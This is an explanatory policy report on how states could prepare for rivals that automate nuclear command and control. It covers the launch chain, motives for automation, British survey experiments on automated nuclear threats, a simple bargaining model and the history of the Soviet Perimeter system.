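# How states can prepare for rivals that automate nuclear command and control

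## What automating nuclear command means and why a rival might do it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each organises its command differently. The American version comprises more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate cited in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. Its operators have to meet the conflicting demands that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order.

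Computers have done part of the work of nuclear command and control since the 1950s, when an American air-defence network called SAGE began to process radar data and track bombers. Governments now worry that a state might let machines do the rest, including launching the weapons. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that most nuclear-armed states have a policy of human judgement and authorisation. These policies could change, so other states need to work out beforehand what a rival could automate, why it might want to, and how they could respond.

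### From sensor to launch

The American chain of command has six links: detection, assessment, decision, authentication, transmission and firing. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows a launch order along this chain during an imagined Russian first strike.

Satellites first detect the heat of a missile's rocket engine, and ground radars then track the missile. Much of this detection work has been automated for decades. By the 1970s American satellites were automatically separating missile plumes from background heat, and today, according to Saltini and colleagues, software automatically raises an alert once the data pass preset thresholds. In the United States at least two independent sensor systems must detect the threat first, though Hays says satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Newer software sorts true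 tracks from false ones. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes a program that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing the program for the US Space Force in 2024.

The next step is to assess whether an attack is under way and what it is aimed at. Software computes each missile's path, point of impact and time to impact, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases to catch false alarms. Meanwhile, officers and officials confer over secure lines, first about the warning data, then about the attack, and finally about carrying out the president's orders. According to Hays, they have 15 to 30 minutes in an intercontinental attack, but only a few minutes if the missiles come from a submarine or from close by. A machine could take over the judgment of whether an attack is under way.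 Agahi objects that software able to detect a launch may still fail to recognise a threat, because that depends on political context the software may lack.

The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. An aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans, and the president chooses a prepared option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis. Command-centre software already sets out the options and their consequences. AI could add a forecast of how the enemy would respond to each option or, at the extreme, make the choice itself.

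Authentication proves that the order is genuine. The president identifies himself with codes from a card, the command centre turns his decision into a short encrypted message, and the crews compare that message with sealed codes they hold. Software composes the message within moments, but only after a human has decided. A machine that launched weapons on its own would also need valid codes, so its builders would have to store the codes inside it or remove the requirement for them.

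The command centre sends messages by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) lists some transmission functions that states have already automated, such as rockets that beam launch codes down to silos and the rapid retargeting of missiles. AI could also steer messages around jamming faster than any operator. Hays rates this a medium risk because rerouting software might cut out an official who should be part of the exchange, and so shift authority without anyone intending it.

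People are involved again at the firing stage, where two operators must each confirm the order and act on it. Electronic locks, which their designers meant to slow the process down, keep most American weapons from arming without the right code. A machine could replace the operators. Little can be corrected after this stage, because although a bomber can turn back, nobody can disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

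A rival's command chain will look different, so the link its government is most tempted to automate may differ too. China's network is simpler and has no Cold War hardware to refit, so Saltini and colleagues expect China to adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan keep their command centres close to their capitals under collective bodies, which leaves them more exposed to a single strike.

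### Degrees of automation

"Automation" can refer to any part of nuclear command and control, from maintenance scheduling to launch, so a report that a rival has automated its nuclear command means little unless we know which part is automated.

The mildest form is decision support, in which software sorts warning data or proposes options and a human still decides. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire argues that AI belongs throughout NC3, except in the decision to use the weapons. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists some features of lower-risk uses: the stakes are small, people have time to review the output and clear criteria for evaluating it, and they can isolate the system if it fails. Software that predicts when an antenna will need repair easily meets these conditions. A program that tells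 a president with ten minutes left that the attack is real fails most of them, even though a human formally decides. Hays puts such advice in his highest class of risk if time pressure leads leaders to treat it as authoritative.

The usual safeguard is called a human "in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* says that in practice this has meant a person who checks what the systems report, deals with technical faults and makes the launch decision. The term obscures the risk that a state could leave the launch decision to a person but no longer have anyone checking the reports.

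Predelegation is further along the scale, and means giving officers below the head of state or government advance authority to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't require a computer, but software can trigger it by monitoring for certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions at home and silence from the leadership, and then passing launch authority to an officer on duty. *Delegating Destruction* (2026), a study of nuclear threats by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz, describes the Soviet Perimeter system as working this way, with a person still needed to fire the weapons.

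Automated launch is the most extreme form of automation. Once someone has switched the system on, it can fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision. People still design the system and may keep the power to override it. An outside government therefore needs to know who or what takes the final step in a launch, and whether anyone can still prevent it. A law that orders retaliation after a leader's death doesn't settle either question, because it can leave open whether an officer or a computer carries out the order.

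### Fixed rules and machine learning

Engineers can build any of these systems in two ways. One is to write explicit rules that specify what the system does when its sensors register a given signal. Mishra and Reiner call such systems deterministic, because the same input always produces the same output. They note that missile early warning relies on rule-based software, and that nuclear planners have long preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify. The other way is machine learning, where a program derives its behaviour from patterns in a set of examples called training data.

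An engineer can read a fixed rule and work out what it will do in a case nobody has tried. A trained network contains no readable list of rules, so testers have to run examples through it and hope that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. This difference matters more than repeatability, since a trained network with its settings frozen can also return the same answer every time.

Machine learning is poorly suited to nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that there is no extensive record of real nuclear war to train on. Military data are generally scarcer than commercial data, and a system trained on simulations would inherit the simulations' assumptions. An enemy could also poison the training data or feed the sensors deceptive inputs. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists unreliable output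 among the factors that may slow adoption.

Fixed rules do not guarantee safety either. The flight-control software behind the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 followed rules that engineers had written. But whether a rival's system is rule-based or learned makes a practical difference to a neighbouring state. Its spies might discover what triggers a rule-based system, and the government could then keep its own forces from setting it off. Nobody, including the owner, could list everything that would trigger a learned system.

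### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

Coercion means using threats to stop an action or to force one. Deterrence is the first kind, such as threatening to strike back if attacked. Compellence is the second, such as threatening to strike unless a rival withdraws. Scholars generally regard compellence as harder because the state that yields does so publicly, people tend to be more determined to keep what they have than others are to change it, and the concession may leave the loser weaker in the next dispute.

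A nuclear threat works only if its target believes it. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, for example from submarines that the attacker could not find. When two enemies both have this capability, neither can destroy the other without exposing itself to destruction in return, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. A leader who fired first would invite the ruin of his own country, so a threat to do so over a limited prize sounds like a bluff. The stigma on nuclear use makes such threats doubtful even against states without nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that these weapons achieve much beyond self-defence.

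Thomas Schelling, the best-known theorist of nuclear bargaining, argued that a state can get round this difficulty by raising the risk of war, rather than threatening certain war, and waiting for the other side to lose its nerve. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent a crash. Theorists call this tying hands, which means making a threat believable by removing one's own ability to back out.

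An automated threat is a threat of nuclear use that a machine is supposed to carry out if an opponent crosses a stated line. Its appeal is that it commits a leader more firmly than public vows, forces on high alert or predelegated launch authority, all of which still require someone to choose to fire. An automated system fires when its conditions are met, even if firing has become senseless, unless its designers have built in a check on the consequences.

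### Three motives

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later essay by Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), gives three reasons why a state might automate nuclear command. One is fear of decapitation, an attack meant to kill a state's leaders or cut their links to the forces. If killing the leaders would prevent a counterstrike, an enemy has an incentive to target them in the first minutes of a war. A machine that can retaliate without them removes that incentive. Predelegation, which gives subordinates the authority to launch in advance, addresses the same fear, but leaders must then decide how far down that authority should pass. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, wonders whether it should end up with a 50-year-old in Nebraska or a 35-year-old in West Germany. A ruler who distrusts his officers may prefer automation to predelegation.

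A state might also automate early because it fears rapid conventional defeat. AI may speed up non-nuclear war so much that the state could lose its forces, and soon afterwards its leaders, before it had decided how to respond. But SIPRI (2025) warns that pressure for faster reactions may itself raise the risk of miscalculation and error, so a state that acts on this fear could add to its own danger.

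A rival might also automate nuclear command to coerce an opponent from a weak position. A government losing on the battlefield might announce that a machine will fire nuclear weapons if its opponent goes any further. A leader facing defeat may accept a gamble that he would otherwise refuse. Nuclear powers have tried blackmail without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the United States in the Taiwan Strait crisis and Pakistan in the Kargil War of 1999, though sceptics count Kargil as a failure. Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments in Britain offer some evidence that automation would strengthen such threats.

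Other states can help reduce a government's fear of decapitation. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that stronger second-strike forces reduce the temptation to automate for defensive purposes, since a government confident that its submarines will survive has less need to automate retaliation. Its rivals therefore have an interest in not threatening those submarines or the leadership's communications, and in saying that they won't. Military planners may not welcome this, because these are valuable targets. Similar measures should also reduce the fear of conventional defeat, although the assurances would have to cover conventional forces as well.

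Reassurance is much less effective with a state that automates in order to take something from others. If its threat wins concessions, that state and every government watching will learn that automation works as a means of coercion. Rivals would do better to reduce what the state can gain from the threat, by maintaining forces that can stop it from taking what it wants, announcing penalties in advance, and keeping a capacity to retaliate that it cannot doubt.

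The same automated system can serve both defence and coercion, and one government can want both. The system's trigger is a better guide to its purpose than the government's stated reasons. A system set to respond to nuclear explosions on home soil threatens, errors aside, only those who attack first, whereas one set to fire when foreign aircraft come to the aid of an invaded neighbour protects a conquest. Assurances offered to the rival in quiet years do little harm if it turns out to be a coercer, but the same assurances offered in reply to an ultimatum look like a concession.

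### Why it may never happen

There is a good case that no leader will go this far. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that politicians would not let an AI pick a Supreme Court nominee, so they will hardly let one make the most important decision of their lives. It adds that any such plan would cause a public outcry and require changing a command system that has cost billions and goes back three generations. These arguments apply better to the United States than to a ruler who answers to no electorate and expects to be the first target. The Soviet leadership did build Perimeter, but it kept a human at the end of the process, which supports the sceptics.

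Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, partly because leaders dislike losing control, but also because machines fail and can do so too fast for anyone to step in. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock-market value within minutes, according to their journal article, or hundreds of billions, according to their essay. The market recovered, but a city hit by a nuclear warhead would not. Hackers might also try to start a war between two of their enemies, or a hostile state might try to disable the retaliation system. Keeping a human as a check helps less than it seems to, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. These dangers threaten the state that automates as well as its enemies, so even an aggressive government has a selfish reason not to automate.

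A rival could, however, claim to have automated its nuclear command without building anything. Outsiders would struggle to check, since no state is likely to share the system's source code and let an enemy search it for weaknesses. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a reasonable chance that the system exists may be enough to make a government consider backing down. Because there are many reasons not to automate, a false or half-true claim seems more likely than a real system, and other states would have to respond without knowing whether the claim was true.

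## The British experiments on automated nuclear threats

History offers almost no cases for testing the argument that automation makes nuclear threats more believable, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested it with survey experiments in Britain. They described an imagined crisis to two samples of the public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs). They compared reactions to a nuclear threat that Vladimir Putin would carry out himself with reactions to one that a computer would carry out. They chose Britain because it has nuclear weapons and leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia, where the crisis takes place. Another advantage was that the polling company YouGov could supply a panel of MPs, which few countries have.

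### A Russian ultimatum over Estonia

The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding much of the east, Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain must help to defend under Article 5 of the NATO treaty. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. He says he will do so immediately at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz avoided a threat of all-out attack because respondents might have dismissed it as suicidal.

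In the human-controlled version, respondents read that "Putin would make the final decision whether or not to use nuclear weapons". British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the automated version, Putin also announces that the response will be "completely automated", with Russia's artificial intelligence systems launching a weapon if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. A computer, rather than Putin, makes the final decision. The agencies again confirm the order, but add that the launch system is switched on. Some of the difference in people's answers may therefore come from this extra sign of preparation, rather than from who makes the decision.

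Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they recruited 800 people through the survey platform Prolific and showed each person one of the two versions. In February 2024 they repeated it with about 1,060 people, without the sentences about who makes the final decision, because a real system might have an override and they thought the starker original wording could have inflated the effect.

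In October 2024 YouGov surveyed 117 MPs using the softer wording. Because the sample was so small, every MP saw both versions, in random order. This makes small effects easier to detect, but it also lets respondents see what the researchers are varying. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier draft of the article, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite research that found little sign of people adjusting their answers to please researchers. They add that a wish to look consistent would shrink the difference between an MP's two answers.

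### The answers

On average, the 2023 respondents put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. They were also less willing to cross the line when a computer was in charge, with 20 percent strongly opposed, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin was in charge. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it, which Schwartz and Horowitz attribute to Britain's treaty commitment and a suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

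Automation also raised the perceived chance of an accident by over 13 points. An accident here meant that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even though NATO had not crossed the line.

Schwartz and Horowitz had expected the automated threat to increase fear of Russia, support for military spending and opposition to giving up British nuclear weapons, but they found no significant effect on any of these. People who had just read an explicit nuclear threat were already alarmed, so automation could do little to alarm them further. In the draft, Schwartz and Horowitz also compared the explicit threats with a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, and found that the explicit threats did cause a backlash, including more support for military spending. A state that openly threatens nuclear use seems to provoke this backlash, and automating the threat seems to add little to it.

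Most of these results held with the softer wording used in 2024. The exception was willingness to back down, where the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

In their August 2026 essay, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation made the British public "over 13" points, rather than 12.3 points, more likely to believe that Russia would fire. This figure probably comes from the 2024 survey, because they mention a sample of more than 1,000 people, which fits that survey and not the 2023 one. The main text of the journal article gives no number for that result. Fear of accidents also rose by just over 13 points in 2023, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

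The MPs answered differently. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5 percent when Putin would decide and 39.1 percent when a computer would, and the risk of an accident at 26.3 and 28.2 percent. Neither difference was significant. Yet their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower under the automated threat. Nine points is only about ten people in a sample of 117, but a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ .02).

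Handing the decision to a machine shifted the MPs' support by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Moving from the vague warning to an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control shifted it by 0.39 points, about twice as much.

Politicians usually react to survey experiments much as the public does. Schwartz and Horowitz cite political scientist Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired experiments, in which over 98 percent of the effects ran in the same direction for both groups. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public, though they admit that the average MP is not a nuclear expert. They also suggest that MPs may have more trust in the tests a government would run before switching such a system on. If leaders elsewhere share that trust, fear of accidents will be less likely to stop them from automating.

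### Chicken and the roped climbers

The theory behind the experiments starts from the game of chicken. Each driver does best if the other swerves, and worst if neither does. A driver should therefore hold his course if he expects the other to swerve, and swerve if he doesn't. Throwing his steering wheel out of the window works because it shows the other driver that he can no longer swerve. It fails if the other driver doesn't see it, and both die if the other driver has just thrown out his own wheel.

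A leader who must personally order a nuclear strike can still decide not to, which makes the threat harder to believe. Schelling's solution was to raise the risk of war instead of threatening certain war, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountaineers roped together. One of them can't convincingly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But he can move closer to the edge, and his partner may give in before somebody slips.

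An automated launch system would combine the two devices. It would commit the leader to firing if the opponent crosses the line, as the discarded wheel commits the driver, and it might also fire by mistake, as the climber might slip. Schwartz and Horowitz think the risk of a mistake could help the coercer, because a target that fears accidents has one more reason to back down. A small model shows that whether they are right depends on what happens to the system after the target gives in.

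### A worked example

Suppose that a target state is deciding whether to cross a coercer's line. Let V be the value of what it would concede by holding back, which for Britain would include Estonia's independence and NATO's reputation. Let L be the loss it would suffer from nuclear use, and p the chance of nuclear use if it crosses the line, whether deliberate or accidental. The expected loss from crossing is p times L, so a target that goes by expected value crosses the line if

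pL < V.

The numbers in this example are invented. If L is three times V, the tipping point is a one-in-three chance of nuclear use. If humans control the threat and p is 0.30, the expected loss is 0.90V and the target crosses the line. If automation raises p to 0.42, about the same increase as in the 2023 survey, the expected loss is 1.26V and the target retreats.

The increase matters here only because the tipping point lies between 0.30 and 0.42. A target that put L at twice V would defy both threats, and one that put it at five times V would give in to both. This may be one reason the effects in the surveys were modest, since automation can change the minds only of people already close to giving in.

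So far the model assumes that retreat brings safety. Now suppose that the coercer leaves the system on after the target has backed down, and that it has a chance q of firing by mistake. Retreating then costs V plus qL, and the target crosses the line if

(p − q)L < V.

With q at 0.13, the left-hand side is 0.29 times 3V, or 0.87V, and the target is back to defiance.

| Threat | Expected loss from crossing | Cost of retreating | Better choice |
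|---|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled (p = 0.30) | 0.90V | 1.00V | Cross |
| Automated, off after a retreat (p = 0.42) | 1.26V | 1.00V | Retreat |
| Automated, still on after a retreat (p = 0.42, q = 0.13) | 1.26V | 1.39V | Cross |

Fear of accidents therefore helps the coercer only if the target believes that giving in will end the danger. The climber's partner gives in because he expects the climber to step back from the edge. A coercer with an automated system would have to promise to switch it off, which other states would find about as hard to check as the claim to have switched it on.

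The 2023 survey fits this model badly. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after crossing the line by 12.3 points, and the perceived chance of an accident without crossing it by over 13. The extra risk from crossing, p minus q, therefore didn't grow, so anyone who reasoned as in the last row of the table had no new reason to retreat. But strong opposition to crossing nearly doubled. Respondents may have assumed that Russia would turn the machine off once it had Estonia, or few of them may have weighed the danger of leaving it on.

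A government facing such a threat could point this danger out to its public. Nautilus Institute's *cyber operations and nuclear weapons* makes the general point that weapons set to fire automatically are more likely to go off inadvertently. If the system stayed on after the country conceded the territory, the country would still face that risk, so a government that chose to negotiate should insist on a shutdown it can verify before it gives anything up.

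### Why the MPs backed down

The MPs' answers are even harder to reconcile with expected value. Their average estimate of p rose by 0.6 points and their estimate of q by 1.9 points, so the extra risk from crossing the line fell from 12.2 points to 10.9. Taken literally, these figures mean the MPs had slightly less reason to retreat when facing the machine than when facing Putin. The changes are too small to mean much, but they certainly can't explain a nine-point drop in support. The averages could hide offsetting shifts, with MPs near their tipping point growing more fearful and others less so. Schwartz and Horowitz looked for differences between kinds of MP and found little consistent evidence of any.

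One of their two explanations is that an MP might make the same best guess about both threats but feel less sure of it when a computer is in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a machine. This added uncertainty doesn't change the expected value, which depends only on the average.

Uncertainty could change the decision. Suppose an MP would back down if the chance of nuclear use were above 45 percent. She thinks the risk is between 35 and 43 percent if Putin decides whether to launch, and between 15 and 63 percent if a computer does. Both ranges centre on 39 percent, so on expected value she would defy the threat in either case. But if she goes by the highest risk she finds plausible, she would back down only if a computer decides, because only then does the figure exceed 45 percent.

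Schwartz and Horowitz compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent even though he may not exist, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal. The comparison goes too far. If respondents saw nuclear war as an infinite loss, any chance of it would justify surrender, whether people or machines controlled the weapons, yet many respondents refused to surrender. The explanation requires a large but finite loss and people who dislike not knowing the odds.

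The other explanation is that automation gives MPs an easier excuse at home for backing down. An MP who expects voters to hold her responsible for abandoning an ally might prefer to blame an unprecedented machine rather than a familiar kind of threat. In the model, the excuse lowers V because retreating does her less political damage. Suppose that p is 0.39, L is 2.5 units and V is 1 unit. The expected loss from crossing the line is 0.975 units, which is less than V, so the MP crosses. If the excuse cuts V to 0.9 units, she backs down, even though her view of Putin has not changed.

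Some indirect evidence suggests that politicians think about voters in this way. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States, which varied how much public support a nuclear strike had. According to a summary of the work, Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), public support made these policymakers significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a non-nuclear adversary. But ordering a strike is a different decision from giving in to a nuclear threat. The excuse also might not work, since the 2024 survey found no significant increase in the public's willingness to back down.

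The MPs' survey covered the chance of nuclear use, the risk of an accident and support for crossing the line, which isn't enough to tell the explanations apart. Each explanation requires different preparations. If uncertainty is to blame, governments could brief politicians on how such systems work and fail, so that they don't first encounter the idea in a crisis. If MPs want an excuse, a public promise made beforehand would make one harder to find. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that leaders could weaken nuclear threats by declaring that they will not give in to them, though this limits the leaders' options and may raise the risk of escalation.

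### How far the surveys can be trusted

In the scenario, intelligence agencies confirm that the system exists and is switched on, which removes the doubt that would dominate a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty about this could weaken the threat.

Respondents still seem to have doubted that the machine would fire. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use after NATO crossed the line at 39 percent, though it should be close to 100 percent if the machine is certainly switched on and certain to fire. They may have expected the machine to fail or Putin to override it, or they may not have believed the agencies. Whatever the reason, a state that could prove its system was real might get a larger effect than the surveys found, while a state that only announced its system might get a smaller effect.

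All the respondents were British. Britain's own nuclear weapons, its treaty duty to Estonia and a run of unfulfilled Russian threats over Ukraine gave them reasons to stand firm that people in other countries might lack. Other features of the scenario made Russia's threat easier to believe, including its history with Perimeter and the losses it has accepted in Ukraine. Schwartz and Horowitz think these influences roughly cancel out and make the test fair. But the experiments tested one country's reaction to one adversary, and Polish or American respondents might answer differently.

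Answering a survey is also not much like deciding in a crisis. The MPs had no classified briefings, no contact with allies and no responsibility for the outcome, and in a real crisis the prime minister and cabinet would decide. Answers about nuclear war also depend on how researchers frame the choice. In a survey by the researchers Slovic and Post, described in Scientific American, people's answers about whether to kill large numbers of Iranians to save American troops changed a lot with the way the options were presented. The British surveys are better evidence that automation can change opinions than of how much it would affect a government's decisions.

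### Does nuclear blackmail work?

The experiments bear on an older dispute about whether nuclear weapons can coerce anyone. The sceptics Sechser and Fuhrmann combined statistics with case studies and concluded that it is "exceedingly difficult to make coercive nuclear threats believable" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz). Sceptics can also point to Vietnam, where the United States lost a war without using its nuclear weapons.

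The sceptics' closest parallel to the Estonia scenario is the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the new position, but India refused.

Believers in nuclear coercion reply that a state can make its threats credible by having a larger arsenal than its opponent or by raising the risk of war, as Schelling described. Automation is an attempt to solve the credibility problem that Sechser and Fuhrmann identify, and the public's answers suggest that it partly succeeds. Automation did not make MPs more likely to expect nuclear use, which supports the sceptics on credibility. But the MPs' answers also suggest that a threat can become more effective without becoming more believable.

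The war in Ukraine offers a parallel. For *The nuclear factor in the Russian-Ukrainian war*, the Ilko Kucheriv Democratic Initiatives Foundation surveyed 25 foreign policy experts in the autumn of 2025, and 20 thought it unlikely or impossible that Russia would use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Yet SCEEUS judges in *Decoding Russian Nuclear Rhetoric* that Russia's threats at first stopped or delayed military support from some major Western powers. Even a small chance of nuclear war may have been enough to make governments hesitate to send weapons.

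The effect may wear off. SCEEUS adds that the threats have achieved less over time, and a government whose ordinary threats no longer work might find an automated one attractive.

None of this refutes Sechser and Fuhrmann, because the British experiments compared one kind of nuclear threat with another. A threat that lowers parliamentary support for defending Estonia by nine points may still fail to prevent that defence. The scenario is also mixed, since Russia wants to keep NATO from acting, which is deterrence, but also wants NATO to abandon a promise it has already made, which is closer to compellence. A demand that NATO withdraw from territory it already held would be a harder test, and the sceptics' case is strongest there.

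### The incentive to bluff

If automation strengthens a nuclear threat but a real automated system might start a war by accident, a state making threats has an incentive to claim it has such a system without building one. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this incentive.

The worked example shows that a target might back down even if it thinks the coercer is probably lying. Leaving accidents aside, the example sets p at 0.30 if the coercer is bluffing and 0.42 if the system is real. If L is three times V, the target retreats once p passes one in three, which happens when it gives the claim a 28 percent chance of being true. A small change in the stakes makes bluffing much harder. If L is only 2.5 times V, p has to reach 0.40, so the target must be about 83 percent sure that the system exists before it retreats.

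Target governments can also recognize this incentive, so they should discount the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz list several things that might overcome their doubts. A leader who is losing a war may seem desperate enough to automate. A leader can also stake his reputation on a public announcement, since rivals who catch him in a lie will be slower to believe him again. He could also demonstrate the system or send private warnings. He might prefer to stay vague, which lets him raise doubts in his opponent's mind at less risk to his reputation.

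They also think that a claim of automation is easier to believe from an autocrat who distrusts his own military. AI Frontiers argues nearly the opposite, that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to hand over important decisions to anyone or anything. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

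Both views can be right, because they apply to different systems. A ruler who fears his generals has a reason to let a machine retaliate after his death. In the Estonia scenario Putin is alive and in command, so automation would take the decision away from him. Other states should therefore be more sceptical of an automated ultimatum from a living autocrat than of a claim that he has automated retaliation in case he is killed.

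Calling the bluff is also dangerous. A leader who has publicly said that his weapons will fire automatically faces humiliation if his opponent crosses the line and nothing happens, so he might feel obliged to order the strike himself. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, used the term "commitment trap" for threats that put leaders under pressure to carry them out even when doing so is unwise.

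## The Soviet Perimeter system and what outside monitoring can find

Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear attack, is the best guide to how well intelligence services could determine whether a rival's automated system was real. The Soviet Union developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, and Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand. American intelligence tracked one of its tests in 1984 without realising what it was, and accounts from people who worked on it still conflict over whether a human had to give the final order.

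### How Perimeter is said to work

Under normal Soviet procedure, the supreme commander gave the launch order and the General Staff, the highest military body, passed it to the forces. A strike that killed him and destroyed the main command post might therefore have prevented any retaliation. Vitalii Kataev, a former official in the Communist Party's defence department, said that NATO's Pershing II missiles could only have been aimed at the leadership in Moscow, because they couldn't reach most Soviet missiles. His remarks appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a volume of interviews that a contractor compiled for the Pentagon.

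Perimeter was designed to get a launch order through after such a strike. Most public knowledge of it comes from Bruce Blair, a former American missile-launch officer who became a researcher; Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped develop the system; and David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote the history *The Dead Hand*.

The sequence starts when the leadership switches the system on in a crisis. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the General Staff does this by sending a coded message from its war room under Moscow to a radio bunker 40 miles to the south. The message contains part of the unlock codes that normally stop lower ranks from launching missiles, so the bunker can act alone.

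Sensors watch for nuclear explosions on home territory. Accounts differ slightly on what the sensors measure, but together they list light, seismic shock, radiation and air pressure. Other equipment checks whether the bunker is still in contact with the leadership. If it is, the leaders make the decision themselves.

If the sensors have registered explosions and the link is dead, authority to launch passes to the duty officers in the bunker. In an interview carried by Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman describes three or four officers in a concrete globe deep underground. They have a checklist of three conditions: the switch is on, they have lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three are met, they may order retaliation.

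A buried low-frequency antenna then transmits the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets launch and carry radio transmitters over the missile fields, broadcasting launch orders and codes for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book edited by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig. Missiles in silos can launch on this signal without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive it too.

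The Soviet military rehearsed most of this sequence on 13 November 1984. As Blair reconstructs it, the General Staff switched the system on from a mock war room in Leningrad, and a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, which left its silo and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula.

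### Whether a human gave the final order

Blair and Hoffman agree that people staffed the bunker but disagree about what they did. In Hoffman's account, officers decided whether to retaliate. In Blair's, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures", while the equipment composed the launch order and everything else was automatic.

General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had been responsible for their control systems, went further than either of them. In December 1992 he told the Pentagon's contractor that Russia had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre had been destroyed. He said the sensors would set off the command rockets, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger the system, Korobushin replied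 that it was off and would be activated only during a crisis.

Nine months later the same interviewer asked Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger, the same question. Surikov said that his superiors had approved the design but that Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it, so the trigger was never built. Hines and colleagues record that Surikov named Korobushin as the adviser who persuaded Akhromeyev to reject it.

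Podvig's book describes a different automatic design. Once the supreme commander activated it, the system would have launched the command rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set period. Planners dropped this idea because the stop order might not get through. The chapter concludes that "by all indications" the Soviet Union never deployed a version of Perimeter that could launch the rockets automatically, and that launching them requires a human order from the central or a reserve command post.

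Kataev's account supports Korobushin's. As Rijmenants (2010) summarizes it, once the leaders unblock a mechanism at the centre, the sensors alone can launch a command rocket. But Kataev sat in on Korobushin's interview, so the two accounts may not be independent.

It seems more likely than not that a human remained. Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design. Korobushin had a motive to exaggerate, because he was explaining to an American why a US plan that included targeting the Soviet leadership would have been futile. But the evidence is far from conclusive, because both interviews survive only as summaries written from notes, and the two men also contradicted each other on larger matters. Korobushin insisted that Soviet forces had prepared only to retaliate, whereas Surikov said their basic posture was to strike first.

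Some of the disagreement may come from loose use of the word "automatic". Even in the versions with a human in the bunker, the silo missiles launch without their crews, which removes hundreds of people who might have hesitated. The officers in the bunker might not hesitate much either. Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button, but Yarynich thought they might refuse, since retaliating would have little point when half the world was already destroyed. Beudot cites both opinions from Hoffman's book in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*.

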